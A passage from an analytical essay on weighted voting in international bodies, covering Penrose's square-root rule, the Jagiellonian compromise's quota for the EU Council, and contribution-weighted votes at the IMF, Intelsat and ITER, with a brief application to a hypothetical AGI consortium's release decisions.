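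They repeated the analysis for the lower and upper houses of American state legislatures (1984 to 1990), the US House of Representatives (1896 to 1992), the US Senate (1988 to 1996) and national elections in Europe (1950 to 1998). They left out races in which the loser received less than 10% of the vote. The exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every set, and they summarise the overall pattern as roughly −0.1. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so under coin tossing its vote share should have varied about a sixth as much, but it did not.

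Gelman and colleagues then used a simulation to show that the coin-toss model lacked national, regional and state-wide swings. They took the presidential vote in all 435 congressional districts for each election, shifted the national average to 50%, and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states the same sizes as the real ones. These steps removed the swings but kept the differences between districts. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's argument requires. The square-root rule would therefore be appropriate if real elections had no such swings.

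These results also contradict Banzhaf's 1968 claim that the American Electoral College gives citizens of large states too much power. Gelman and his co-authors used forecasts made two months before the presidential elections from 1952 to 1992 and found that a voter's chance of being decisive hardly depended on the state's size. Voters in the smallest states had slightly more influence because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

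An exponent of −0.1 implies weights proportional to the 0.9th power of population. The nation of 400 million in Penrose's example would then have 63 times as many votes as the nation of 4 million, instead of the ten times given by the square-root rule. Gelman and his co-authors hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power, which they think lacks the appeal of a simple rule, and conclude that proportional weights are basically fair. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002), an earlier and more technical paper by Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, also describes other patterns, including one in which the variation in results falls with the logarithm of the number of voters.

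The data come from contests between parties and candidates, but opinion on a single proposal before an international council may be divided differently. Parties adjust their positions to stay competitive, which probably makes elections closer than votes on single proposals would be. The evidence is therefore strong against the exact square root, but weaker as support for any other particular exponent.

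### Should a constitution ignore present opinions?

Supporters of the rule reply that a treaty should not depend on how people vote today. Kirsch and Langner argue that a constitutional treaty sets rules for a generic system over the long run, so its drafters should take an unbiased view and assume that voters are at most weakly dependent. Leech defends the coin toss on the ground that each voter has a right to vote either way, which leads to the same conclusion. Słomczyński and Życzkowski describe their approach as purely normative.

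This reply is partly right, because a treaty that gave extra votes to states whose citizens were often outvoted would need revision whenever opinions changed. Gelman and his co-authors agree, and note that nobody proposes extra electoral votes for Utah and Massachusetts to make up for their distance from the national average. But they distinguish between treating all voters equally and treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat all voters equally and still account for the tendency of voters in the same country to vote alike.

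Grimmett's uniform bias is such a model, and it shows why knowing nothing about the voters is no reason to prefer the coin-toss model. With three voters, the coin-toss model gives the same probability to each of the eight combinations of yes and no, which makes each voter decisive half the time. Uniform bias gives the same probability to each possible total of yes votes, from zero to three, which makes each voter decisive a third of the time. Both models treat the voters alike and favour neither side. With N voters, uniform bias gives each a 1/N chance of being decisive, which is also each voter's Shapley-Shubik index, and the resulting weights are proportional to population. Kirsch and Langner themselves say that this index may suit strongly correlated voters better.

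The reply is also more convincing for delegates than for citizens, because drafters cannot know delegates' future alliances. If citizens voted by coin toss, a country of 100 million would typically divide with a margin of 0.008%. But large shared swings have appeared in every electoral system in the data, over periods as long as a century. Drafters could allow for swings of the usual size without taking sides on any present issue.

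### Equal influence or the greatest benefit

Equal influence is an attractive but incomplete aim, because a council that decided by lottery would achieve it by giving every citizen no influence at all. Machover therefore adds two democratic aims, that citizens' total influence should be large and that the council should rarely overrule the majority of all citizens. He shows that these two aims are equivalent.

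Other authors start from people's welfare. In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson look for the weights that give a union's citizens the greatest total benefit on average. Claus Beisbart, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann apply a similar utilitarian standard to voting rules for the EU Council in *A Utilitarian Assessment of Alternative Decision Rules in the Council of Ministers* (2005).

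Suppose that citizens each gain 1 when the common decision matches their view and lose 1 when it does not. If a state's voters favour a proposal by a margin of M, adopting it brings them a net gain of M, and rejecting it a net loss of M. The delegates' votes show which side won in each state but not by how much, so the best available estimate of the margin is the state's average margin. In this simple case, the best rule therefore weights each delegate's vote by that average and adopts the proposal if the yes votes exceed a quota of half the total weight.

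This is Penrose's second route again, and two related aims lead to the same weights. In *On Penrose’s Square-root Law*, Kirsch wants the division of votes in the council to be as close as possible to the division among all citizens. Grimmett reports that the average squared difference between the two is smallest when each state's weight equals its average margin. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* calls the difference the *democracy deficit*. No set of weights can keep it at zero for every possible division of the voters, but if all citizens vote independently, square-root weights make it as small as possible on average.

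Słomczyński and Życzkowski cite both welfare papers as further arguments for the square-root formula. The papers support it only if citizens' interests vary independently, because only then does the average margin grow with the square root of population. If a country's citizens tend to gain or lose together, maximising welfare leads to proportional weights. Someone who rejects equal influence as an aim can still accept the square-root rule on welfare grounds, but all of these arguments require something close to independence.

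Welfare calculations, unlike the equal-influence criterion, also depend on how much is at stake. If each citizen of one state stands to gain or lose twice as much as each citizen of another, the first state should have twice the weight per head. This is hard to use in a treaty because every government would claim that its people had the most to lose. Grimmett also mentions work by Koriyama and colleagues in which each further success is worth less to a citizen than the one before. With proportional weights, citizens of large states are on the winning side more often, so this assumption moves some weight back to small states. It is a better reason than the coin toss for choosing weights between equal and proportional, but it does not single out the square root.

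### Whom a delegate represents

The square-root rule also depends on each state's delegates casting all their votes for the side that won at home. If they divided their votes in proportion to national opinion, each citizen in a state of N would control 1/N of the state's weight. Citizens of different states would then have equal influence only if weights were proportional to population, even if everyone voted by coin toss.

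Real governments only loosely follow the majority opinion of their citizens. Kirsch and Langner point out that a government represents only the people who voted for the parties that formed it. In Grimmett's model, every state holds a ballot on each proposal. Real citizens instead elect a government every few years on many issues at once, and its delegate may then vote on something that never came up in the campaign.

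When delegates don't always vote as their national majority wants, citizens have less influence, but this does not necessarily change the formula. If a delegate votes with the majority 75% of the time and against it 25% of the time, each citizen has half the influence that perfect representation would give. If all governments are equally unreliable, the ratios between states stay the same. The ratios change if some governments follow their majorities more reliably than others, and a citizen has no influence if the delegate's vote is unrelated to what the majority wants.

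Turnout also complicates the comparison. Under the coin-toss model, if only half the people vote, each voter has about 41% more influence than if everyone voted. Treaties still use population because states also represent children and other residents who cannot vote. Gelman and his co-authors find this acceptable but admit that it goes beyond calculating who is decisive.

### From weight to power

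The square-root rule prescribes each state's voting power, but a treaty can only set weights and a quota. This is a small problem in a body of 27 states. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculate a quota that keeps each EU member's share of the voting power within about 0.01 percentage points of its share of the weight. Machover says that the rule can be implemented closely if there are enough members, "say, 15 or more". A computer can also find the weights that produce the desired powers, for any quota from a simple majority to just short of unanimity.

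Fewer distributions of voting power are possible in smaller bodies. Gelman and his co-authors give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes who decide by simple majority. The first three have a voting power of 1/2 each, and the fourth has none, because its two votes can never change the result. Four states with 144, 81, 36 and 4 million people would have these weights under the square-root rule. The smallest state's citizens would have no influence, even though it would have 6.9% of the votes for 1.5% of the people, and the other three states would have equal power despite their different sizes.

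*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* addresses a separate question, whether calculated voting power corresponds to influence in real bargaining. In its experiment, people holding blocks of votes of different sizes negotiated in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that these blocks gave their holders, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. Despite what the title may suggest, this does not answer the objection about citizens raised by Gelman and his co-authors, because the experiment tests power inside a council and their objection concerns how often national votes are close.

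### Delegates deciding on the release of an AI model

Suppose an AGI consortium's delegates must decide whether to release a model. The member states could agree that all their citizens should have equal influence, since that is a choice about goals. They could also bring voting power fairly close to the intended proportions if the consortium had enough members and someone checked the weights and quota first.

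Independence would be much harder to defend. Few citizens could examine the model, so most would rely on the same statements from its developers, their own government and the press, and opinions within a country would tend to shift together. The calculations above also assume that states vote independently of one another, but their delegates would be reading the same test results. If a test revealed an obvious danger, most delegates would probably oppose release and the weights would hardly matter. The weights would matter when national interests diverged, for instance over which countries' companies or armed forces could use the model. Each population would then have reason to support its own government, as in Grimmett's polarised case, which points to weights proportional to population.

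The stakes of a release may also be lopsided, which affects the quota more than the weights. Suppose every state divides two to one, supporters of release each gain 1, and opponents each lose 1.5 if it goes ahead. A state that votes yes then gains a net 1/6 per inhabitant, and a state that votes no loses 2/3. Release would increase total welfare only if the states in favour had more than 80% of the population. With equal gains and losses, a simple majority of the population would be enough.

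The link between delegates and their national majorities would be weak even in democracies. Governments would not hold a referendum on each model, and they might keep some test results secret. Voters could punish a government afterwards, but they would be judging it on taxes and health care at the same time. The best defence of this premise is that the link might be about equally weak in all the democratic members, which would leave the ratios between them unchanged.

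The premise fails for a state without free elections. Its citizens cannot choose the government, so they have no vote that could decide anything, and no weight for the delegate would give them influence equal to that of citizens elsewhere. The average-margin argument gives the delegate a weight of zero if the delegate's vote is unrelated to what most people in the country want, because such a vote carries no information about their interests. An unelected government that did respond to public opinion would deserve more than zero on this reasoning, but drafters could hardly measure how much.

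Such a state might still demand votes because it could supply chips or refuse to comply, but neither reason depends on its population. If the treaty counted its population anyway, the square-root rule would limit the effect. An autocracy of 100 million would have five times the weight of a democracy of 4 million, compared with 25 times under proportional weights. This is a practical advantage of the rule, but it is unrelated to Penrose's reasons for proposing it.

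## The Jagiellonian compromise and its calculated quota

The Jagiellonian compromise gives each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and uses a formula to set the quota. In today's EU, the quota would be about 61.6% of the total weight. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed the system for the EU Council in 2004. The press called it a compromise because it would have given the largest states more power than the Nice weights did, but less than the double majority would.

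Penrose's argument prescribes each state's voting power, but square-root weights alone do not produce that power. If every decision needed unanimity, for example, Malta and Germany would have equal power whatever their weights. In *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007) use the term *inverse problem* for finding weights and a quota that give each state its intended power. They keep the square-root weights and adjust only the quota, instead of having a computer search for 27 separate weights.

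### Finding the quota

Słomczyński and Życzkowski started with the 25 members the EU had in 2004. They calculated each state's share of the voting power at different quotas and divided it by the state's share of the weight, so a ratio of 1 means power matches weight. Large states have a ratio above 1 under simple majority and below 1 near unanimity, where all members are equally powerful. The reverse is true for small states. Each state's ratio therefore has to pass 1 at some quota in between. All 25 did so at almost the same quota, near 62%, although there was no obvious reason for them to coincide.

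For 27 members the best quota was 61.4%, and Kirsch and Langner found 61.5% with slightly later data. To check that this was not peculiar to Europe, Słomczyński and Życzkowski generated random populations for imaginary unions of different sizes. In each case they found a quota at which power and weight roughly matched. It varied little between unions of the same size but fell as the number of members grew:

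| Members | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best quota | 66.0% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

With ever more members, the best quota appears to approach 50%.

### Where the formula comes from

Drafters do not need to repeat this search, because a formula gives nearly the same result:

quota = ½ × (1 + √(total population) ÷ sum of the square roots of the members' populations)

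The formula assumes that each delegate votes by coin toss, so the yes votes have half the total weight on average. If the weights add up to 1, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yes votes' weight typically strays from that average, is half the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With square-root weights, this is half of √(total population) divided by the sum of the square roots of the members' populations. The formula therefore puts the quota exactly one standard deviation above the average.

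A member is decisive when the other members' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than its own weight. This range is as wide as the member's weight, and the distance from the average total of the others' yes votes up to the range's midpoint is the same for every member. If all totals in the range were equally likely, or if their likelihood changed linearly, the chance of being decisive would be proportional to the member's weight. The likelihoods actually follow something close to a bell curve, which is straightest one standard deviation from the mean, where it switches between bending downwards and bending upwards.

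The formula also keeps the share of winning coalitions roughly constant. About 16% of the results on a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of coalitions can pass a decision, however many members there are. Under unanimity, each new member halves that share.

A bell curve is a good approximation for 27 states but a rough one for a handful. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal treshold and π*, describe an imaginary union with one state of 49 million people, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. The square roots are in the ratio 7 to 4 to 1, so the seven states have 22 votes in all. The total population is 100 million, whose square root is 10 on the same scale. The formula gives ½ × (1 + 10/22), or 72.7%, which is 16 votes. Counting all 128 coalitions gives these shares of the voting power:

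| Votes needed | State of 49 million | Each state of 16 million | Each state of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (simple majority) | 42.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| 14 | 30.1% | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| 16 (formula) | 34.9% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| 17 | 27.0% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| 22 (unanimity) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| *Share of the weight* | *31.8%* | *18.2%* | *4.5%* |

The formula does much better than simple majority or unanimity, but a quota of 14 votes brings each state's voting power closer to its weight. If a decision needs 16 votes, the largest state has a veto, because the other six have only 15 between them, whereas a quota of 14 lets them outvote it. With so few members, drafters should count the coalitions instead of relying on the formula.

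Życzkowski and Słomczyński also offer a shortcut that depends only on the number of members: ½ + 1/√(π × number of members). It averages the formula over random populations and gives just under 61% for 27 states. For ten members it gives 67.8%, compared with 66.0% in the earlier simulations, which generated the random populations differently. The formula itself is lowest when all members have the same population. For ten members that minimum is 65.8%, so the calculated quota for a small body is always close to two-thirds or above it.

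### Who would gain and who would lose

Słomczyński and Życzkowski compared their rule with the double majority of the draft European constitution, which the Treaty of Lisbon later adopted. These are some of the resulting shares of voting power:

| Member | Population (millions) | Double majority | Jagiellonian compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.5 | 11.87% | 9.54% |
| France | 59.6 | 8.74% | 8.12% |
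| Italy | 57.3 | 8.44% | 7.96% |
| Spain | 41.6 | 6.37% | 6.79% |
| Poland | 38.2 | 5.89% | 6.50% |
| Netherlands | 16.2 | 3.51% | 4.22% |
| Greece | 11.0 | 2.88% | 3.49% |
| Ireland | 4.0 | 2.02% | 2.09% |
| Latvia | 2.3 | 1.82% | 1.61% |
| Malta | 0.4 | 1.58% | 0.66% |

The double majority favours the largest and the smallest members because it counts both states and population. Counting states gives every member equal power, and counting population adds power in proportion to each state's population. In this table, a state's share under the double majority is roughly 1.5% plus 0.12 percentage points per million inhabitants. This estimate is about half a point too low for Germany and within about 0.2 points for the other states.

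On a graph of power against population, the double majority is nearly a straight line, while the square-root rule is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The double majority gives the smallest and largest states more power than the square-root rule does, and medium-sized states less. Penrose predicted in 1952 that requiring both majorities would favour large countries.

Shares that differ from the square root are unfair only under Penrose's premises, and the evidence from elections supports weights much closer to population. By that standard, Germany's 11.87% is too low rather than too high, because it had about 17% of the population of those 27 states. The smallest states' advantage is harder to justify by counting citizens, but it follows from treating members as equals.

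### Today's 27 members

The table above uses populations from 2003, includes the United Kingdom and leaves out Croatia. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018), in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, calculated how the British departure would change the shares. Under the double majority, Poland's share would rise by more than 28%, the largest gain of any member, while Malta's would fall by more than 4% even though one fewer state would share the power. One reason was that the number of members needed to pass a decision would fall from 16 to 15. If it had stayed at 16, the large states would have lost power and the small ones would have gained it. Under the Jagiellonian compromise, every remaining state's share would rise by about the same proportion, roughly 9%.

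Grimmett gives exact square-root figures for the 27 members without the UK, based on 2017 populations. The next table compares them with approximate double-majority figures for the 2026 populations. Each cell lists the double-majority figure first and the Jagiellonian compromise figure second.

| Member | Share of power | Voting power | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.0% → 9.9% | 0.21 → 0.21 | 79% → 64% |
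| France | 10.1% → 9.0% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 67% → 58% |
| Poland | 6.4% → 6.8% | 0.11 → 0.14 | 42% → 44% |
| Malta | 1.7% → 0.7% | 0.03 → 0.015 | 11% → 5% |

Poland would still gain from the change, but less than it would have before Brexit. Germany's share of the power would fall by about a sixth, yet the second column shows that its vote would decide the result as often as it does now, because more coalitions could pass a decision. France's vote would decide slightly more often. Both would become somewhat less able to block proposals and somewhat more able to get them adopted. Machover observes that governments care considerably more about blocking, so the largest states would probably still regard the change as a loss. Malta would lose by all three measures.

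Blocking would also take more states. With the 2026 populations that the Council of the European Union (2025) adopted, a group would need more than 38.4% of the weight to block a proposal. The four largest members have about 35%, so at least five states would be needed, even though the compromise sets no minimum number of blockers. Today, four can block a Commission proposal.

Under the Jagiellonian compromise, the six states that withheld support for the Mercosur agreement in January 2026 would have had 28.7% of the weight. Italy's opposition would have raised that to about 37%, still not enough to block, so the Commission would have had less reason to offer Italy concessions. Poland, which campaigned hardest for square-root weights, would have been no closer to stopping the agreement.

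### Can small states have a second test?

The smallest members might accept the lower weights if a decision also needed a minimum number of states. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, calculated how this requirement would affect the share of coalitions able to pass a decision in an EU of 27 that included the UK. Without it, the share was 16.4%, compared with 12.8% under the double majority and 2.0% under the Nice rules.

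If a decision also needed the support of 15 members, the quota that best matched power to the square roots would rise to 68.3%, and only 5.7% of coalitions could win. If it needed 20 members, fewer than 0.1% could. A lower quota would make decisions easier to pass but match power to the square roots less closely. Ease of passing decisions is one of the compromise's main attractions, so adding protection for small states would remove much of the rule's benefit.

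### Rounding

Square roots are rarely whole numbers, so treaty drafters have to round the weights. Kurth shows that rounding can matter a great deal in a small body. In his first example, four countries have 45.05%, 25.03%, 20.03% and 9.89% of the weight. The first and fourth countries together have 54.94%, slightly less than the 54.95% that the second, third and fourth have together.

Rounding the weights to three decimals gives the first and fourth countries 55.0% together and the other group 54.9%, which reverses the order of the two groups. The best quota then jumps from just under 55% to between 65.1% and 70.1%, and the remaining mismatch between power and weight doubles. In a second example, rounding happens to halve the mismatch.

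Kurth examined all 134 million possible coalitions in the EU and found the best quota at 61.4966%, within a range about two billionths wide. Rounding the weights to more than four decimal places made hardly any difference to how well power matched weight. The exact optimum moves a little every year with the population figures, but the treaty could ignore these changes without noticeable effect. A body with four or nine members, however, should fix the rounded weights first and then use them to test the quota.

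### Does the exact quota matter?

Grimmett objects that nobody has proved the formula. It relies on the weights of random coalitions following a bell curve closely enough, both overall and within the narrow range where each state is decisive. The best theorem on such approximations is too weak to guarantee this for the EU's populations. The evidence is therefore numerical, and Słomczyński and Życzkowski describe their argument as heuristic. This is a modest weakness for the EU, since a computer can check every coalition directly, but a more serious one for a new body whose drafters apply the formula without checking.

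His second objection is stronger. At the calculated quota, the ratio of power to weight for the 27 states is between 0.997 and 1.002. Under simple majority it is between 0.976 and 1.045, so Germany has 4.5% more power than its weight implies and Malta has about 2% less. This error is small compared with the disagreement over whether square roots are the right weights. Every state also has more voting power under simple majority. Germany's is 0.357, compared with 0.211 at the calculated quota. If the aim is to maximize citizens' influence as well as equalize it, simple majority is better.

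Machover, who supports the square-root rule and considers the calculated quota close to ideal, finds that any quota between 55% and 69% would be almost as fair with the same weights. Lower quotas reduce the risk that the Council overrules a majority of all citizens, but he thinks two-thirds would be reasonable for especially important matters. He considers the Council's power to act dangerously small at quotas above about 73%. At about 67%, the four largest states of 2007 could have blocked decisions together, a power they insisted on having. He therefore advises supporters of the rule to argue for the weights and leave the quota open to negotiation.

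The calculated quota also depends on the choice of index. Życzkowski and Słomczyński report that no comparable quota minimizes the mismatch between power and weight under the Shapley-Shubik index, so someone who prefers that index has no reason to choose 61.6% over a nearby figure.

The remaining arguments for the formula are mostly practical. *Degressive proportionality in the European Union*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Słomczyński and Życzkowski, notes that past governments bargained over the Council's quota. A formula gives a starting point that no state has chosen for its own benefit, and it adjusts automatically when members join or leave. These are reasons to have a fixed method, but a plain 60% or two-thirds quota would be just as neutral if governments agreed on it before working out who would gain.

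### Explaining it to voters

The weights are fairly easy to explain. Most people learned about square roots at school, and Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that a simple calculator is enough to compute them. Machover thinks people might accept the weights as a reasonable way to give larger states more votes in total but fewer per head, as the EU did for decades. The quota is harder to explain because justifying it requires the theory of voting power, which he expects most voters and officials to find completely opaque. The shortcut for calculating the quota needs less data, but a treaty article containing π would hardly be easier to defend in a referendum.

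Few voters understand how the double majority distributes power, as supporters of the compromise can point out, but voters can understand the rule, which requires 15 governments representing 65% of the people. To accept that 61.6% is the right quota, they would have to trust mathematicians, who disagree about how much the exact figure matters.

### Sweden, Poland and Hungary

Sweden's scheme of 2000 had roughly square-root weights but a quota of 71.57%, which Machover considers too high for power to match weight closely. The governments chose the Nice weights instead. In 2004, after Słomczyński and Życzkowski had published their proposal, about 50 scientists supported it in an open letter to the EU's governments. It would have given Poland more power than the draft constitution but considerably less than the Nice weights.

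The Polish government nevertheless argued for the compromise at the Brussels summit of June 2007 but, according to Machover, "remained virtually isolated". This is surprising if governments simply seek more voting power, since most members were medium-sized and would have gained. Greece, Portugal and Belgium stood to gain the most in proportion to their size. Machover thought a coalition of such states might one day revive the idea, but none has formed. A gain of half a percentage point in an abstract index may not be worth a quarrel with Germany and France, particularly for governments that seldom expect their votes to be decisive.

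Support next came from Hungary. In 2021 it held the presidency of the Visegrad Group, which also includes Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and the EU was holding a conference on its future. The Hungarian research institute Századvég recommended the Jagiellonian compromise in its *Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union*. It calculated that the group's share of power had fallen from 17% under the Nice rules to 13% under the double majority, and that square-root weights would raise it to 16%. These figures included the UK and left out Croatia, so they overstated the region's potential gain after Brexit, which had raised Poland's share.

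Századvég treated the Nice weights as a fair benchmark because all members had agreed to them. But all members had ratified the Treaty of Lisbon too, so we cannot infer from their consent that one distribution is fairer than the other. The proposal openly served a regional interest, as Poland's campaign had. Governments have promoted the formula when it would give them more power than the alternative on offer, which undermines the claim that it is politically neutral but does not make the mathematics wrong.

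No government appears to be pressing for the compromise in late 2026. The European Parliament has called for a new definition of the qualified majority that would better balance larger and smaller states, but either square-root weights or the 60/60 proposal could provide that. The German demands that Euronews (2026) reported in May instead concern majority voting in areas such as foreign policy. Agence Europe's *Lack of unanimity in EU Council prevents any revision of European Treaties* reports that Danish minister Marie Bjerre, during her country's presidency of the Council, told members of the Parliament that governments did not agree on changing the treaties. Square-root weights would require a treaty change, which both Germany and Malta would have to approve.

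## Votes weighted by money, and double majorities of money and members

The double majority and the square-root rule both use population. Bodies that lend money or build equipment usually use *contribution weights* instead, giving members votes in proportion to the money or capital they put in. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, India has more people than any other member but only 2.63% of the votes (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*), while the United States has 16.49%.

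One reason to weight votes by contribution is that it makes countries willing to pay more. Petróczy cites a model by Blomberg and Broz that treats the IMF as insurance, in which rich countries finance support for poor ones. When votes follow contributions, a country that pays more gains control over how the Fund uses the money, whereas votes based on population would let a majority spend money that others had supplied.

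Weighting votes by contribution also keeps control and ownership together. The members of Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network, owned the satellites in proportion to what each had paid, and their votes matched those shares. Weighted voting can also be convenient. Forethought notes that it spread after the First World War among organisations that managed trade in a single commodity, because they had narrow tasks and could simply count each member's imports or exports.

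The way a consortium measures contributions can favour some members over others. Intelsat's founders estimated each country's future use of the satellites from its telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico (Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The IMF's formula is based on national income, trade and financial flows, and reserves. Boston University argues that it favours rich countries, partly because it counts some cross-border flows twice. Members can also keep their shares after the payments that justified them have ended. Forethought quotes a complaint that some large shareholders of the World Bank, especially the United States, have more influence than their present costs warrant.

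Once the weights are fixed, the quota determines what the largest payer can do. A payer with 40% of the votes can neither pass nor block a decision alone under a 55% quota, but it has a veto under a 65% quota.

### The IMF: a veto with a sixth of the votes

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total, or roughly 0.03% per member. According to the IMF, a member also has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) that it subscribes. The Fund calls these subscriptions "quotas", which are different from the quota of votes needed to pass a decision.

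Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. A list published by the IMF (2016) shows which financial decisions need more. Interest charges and postponed repayments need 70%, while changes in subscriptions and sales of gold need 85%. Petróczy's figures for the ten largest members show how many would have to refuse together:

| Quota | Smallest blocking minority with the US | Smallest blocking minority without the US |
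|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 9 members | more than 9 |
| 70% | 4 members | 7 members |
| 85% | the US alone | 3 members (Japan, China, Germany) |

The United States can therefore veto only decisions that need 85% of the votes, and its share is just 1.49 percentage points above the 15% blocking threshold. No other member can block a decision alone. To pass one of these decisions, the United States needs partners with another 68.5% of the votes.

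The Banzhaf index is misleading here. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the voting power under simple majority, well above its voting weight. When decisions require 85%, it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although only the United States has a veto. The index is calculated as if every member voted by coin toss, and so few of those coalitions would reach 85% that nearly all of them would also fail without Japan. In a real vote, most members often agree and one objects, and of these two countries only the United States could then stop the decision.

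The veto has delayed IMF reform. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a doubling of total subscriptions and a shift of votes towards emerging economies. According to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*, the changes waited more than five years for the US Congress to approve them, which supplied the necessary majority. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise subscriptions by 50%, which would leave voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure Congress's approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. When a government holds a veto in an international body, its legislature may in practice share control of it.

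The United States can also use its veto to block reforms that would end it. Boston University calculates that the US share would fall to 13.99%, too low for a veto, if the Fund redistributed all subscriptions strictly by its own formula, but changing subscriptions needs 85% of the votes. Petróczy instead proposes a quota of 58%, which would lower the American share of the power to 16.94%, close to its weight. About 26% of all coalitions could then pass a decision. She argues that quotas are generally easier to change than weights, but this is doubtful at the IMF, where the founding treaty sets the special majorities and amending it also takes 85%.

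The Fund's Executive Board rarely holds formal votes because it tries to reach consensus. The veto matters mostly because everyone knows the United States could use it. The United States also has influence beyond its votes. According to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*, the Fund reduced its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration.

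### Intelsat: partners to pass, then partners to block

Intelsat's largest payer, the United States, was far more dominant. It began with 61.0 of the 100 votes, according to the British government's published copy of the treaty, the FCDO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Hadshar gives 60.1%. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and the other 15 founders had 18.4 between them. A signatory with less than 1.5 votes could sit on the governing committee only by joining with others to reach that minimum.

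Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. For 14 listed matters, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. These matters included the choice of satellite system, the budget, large contracts, launches and charges for using the satellites. The treaty did not name the United States, but the other 18 founders had only 39 votes between them, so nothing on the list could pass without US support.

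The margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for some of these matters if the committee did not agree within 60 days. The lower margin applied to the choice of satellites for the first global coverage and to particular budget items, contracts and launches in the early programme. The margin stayed at 12.5 for other matters, such as charges and the terms on which new members joined.

The effect of the two margins depended on the founders' votes. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 8.5, while the European founders had 30.5. With the support of all three non-European allies, the United States still needed at least four European votes to meet the 12.5 margin, but none to meet the 8.5 margin. A united Europe could therefore delay the early decisions for 60 days but could not block them permanently. According to Hadshar, the United States had insisted on bringing Japan, Canada and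 Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The quorum was set the same way. The members present had to hold at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, so the United States could block a meeting by staying away, but the European members together could not.

The agreement also protected the United States against dilution. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room for them, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. The American veto was also safe because the treaty defined the special majority relative to the largest vote. A fixed quota does not give this protection, as the IMF's narrow margin shows.

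Under this arrangement, the allies could stop the United States from acting alone on important matters but could never act against it. They also had some influence over how the Communications Satellite Corporation, the private American company that held the US votes, managed the project, because its pay for that work was one of the 14 matters that needed allied votes. Hadshar reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably mattered more in bargaining than in votes.

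The permanent rules, in force from 1973, were much less favourable to the United States. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), voting power on the Board of Governors depended on each member's use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other governors shared any excess equally. The board had about 20 governors, plus up to five who represented regional groups of small users.

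The cap alone did not remove the American veto. A substantive decision could pass with the votes of at least four governors who held two-thirds of the voting shares, but a member with 40% could still prevent this because the others held only 60%. The treaty therefore also let a decision pass if all but three of the governors agreed, whatever their voting shares. As a result, a blocking minority needed at least four governors as well as more than a third of the voting shares. The EU Council today also requires at least four members for a blocking minority.

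A governor with 40% of the votes now needed three partners to block a decision. To pass one, it needed either at least three partners with another 26.7% of the votes or the support of nearly the whole board. Similarly, a meeting could go ahead with all but three of the governors present, regardless of their votes, so the largest user could no longer stop it by staying away.

Amendments to the treaty also had two routes. After approval by an assembly in which each state had one vote, an amendment needed ratification either by two-thirds of the states holding two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment. A state with more than a third of the investment could block the first route, but stopping the amendment also required more than 15% of the states to refuse.

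### ITER: contribution weights behind unanimity

ITER is an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. Its seven members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Forethought reports that votes depend on contributions, with about 45% for the EU and at most about 10% for any other member.

These weights matter less than they seem to, because the main questions require unanimity. Forethought lists these as the budget, the choice of Director-General, changes in how members share the costs, the admission of members and amendments to the agreement. Any one member can block these decisions. Each has a voting power of 1/64, because its vote is decisive in only one of the 64 ways the other six can vote. The EU, which pays for nearly half of the project, therefore has the same formal power over the budget as India.

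The members also needed unanimity to adopt the system of weighted votes. On questions that do go to a weighted vote, the EU's position depends on the quota. Under a simple majority, the EU could pass a decision with one or two partners, but the other six members could outvote it because they have about 55% of the votes between them. ITER's rules protect the largest payer from being outvoted on important questions, but they give every smaller payer the same protection, so any one of the seven members can hold up the budget.

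### Requiring a majority of members as well

Some bodies weight votes by money but also count members, which gives a double majority of money and members. The World Bank, which finances development, uses such rules for amending the charters of some of its constituent organisations. Forethought summarises the rules but leaves out the count of members for the Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which is in Article VIII of that organisation's Articles of Agreement. The World Bank's *United States* gives the American voting shares, dated between December 2025 and April 2026:

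| Organisation | US share of votes | Needed to amend the charter | Can the US block alone? |
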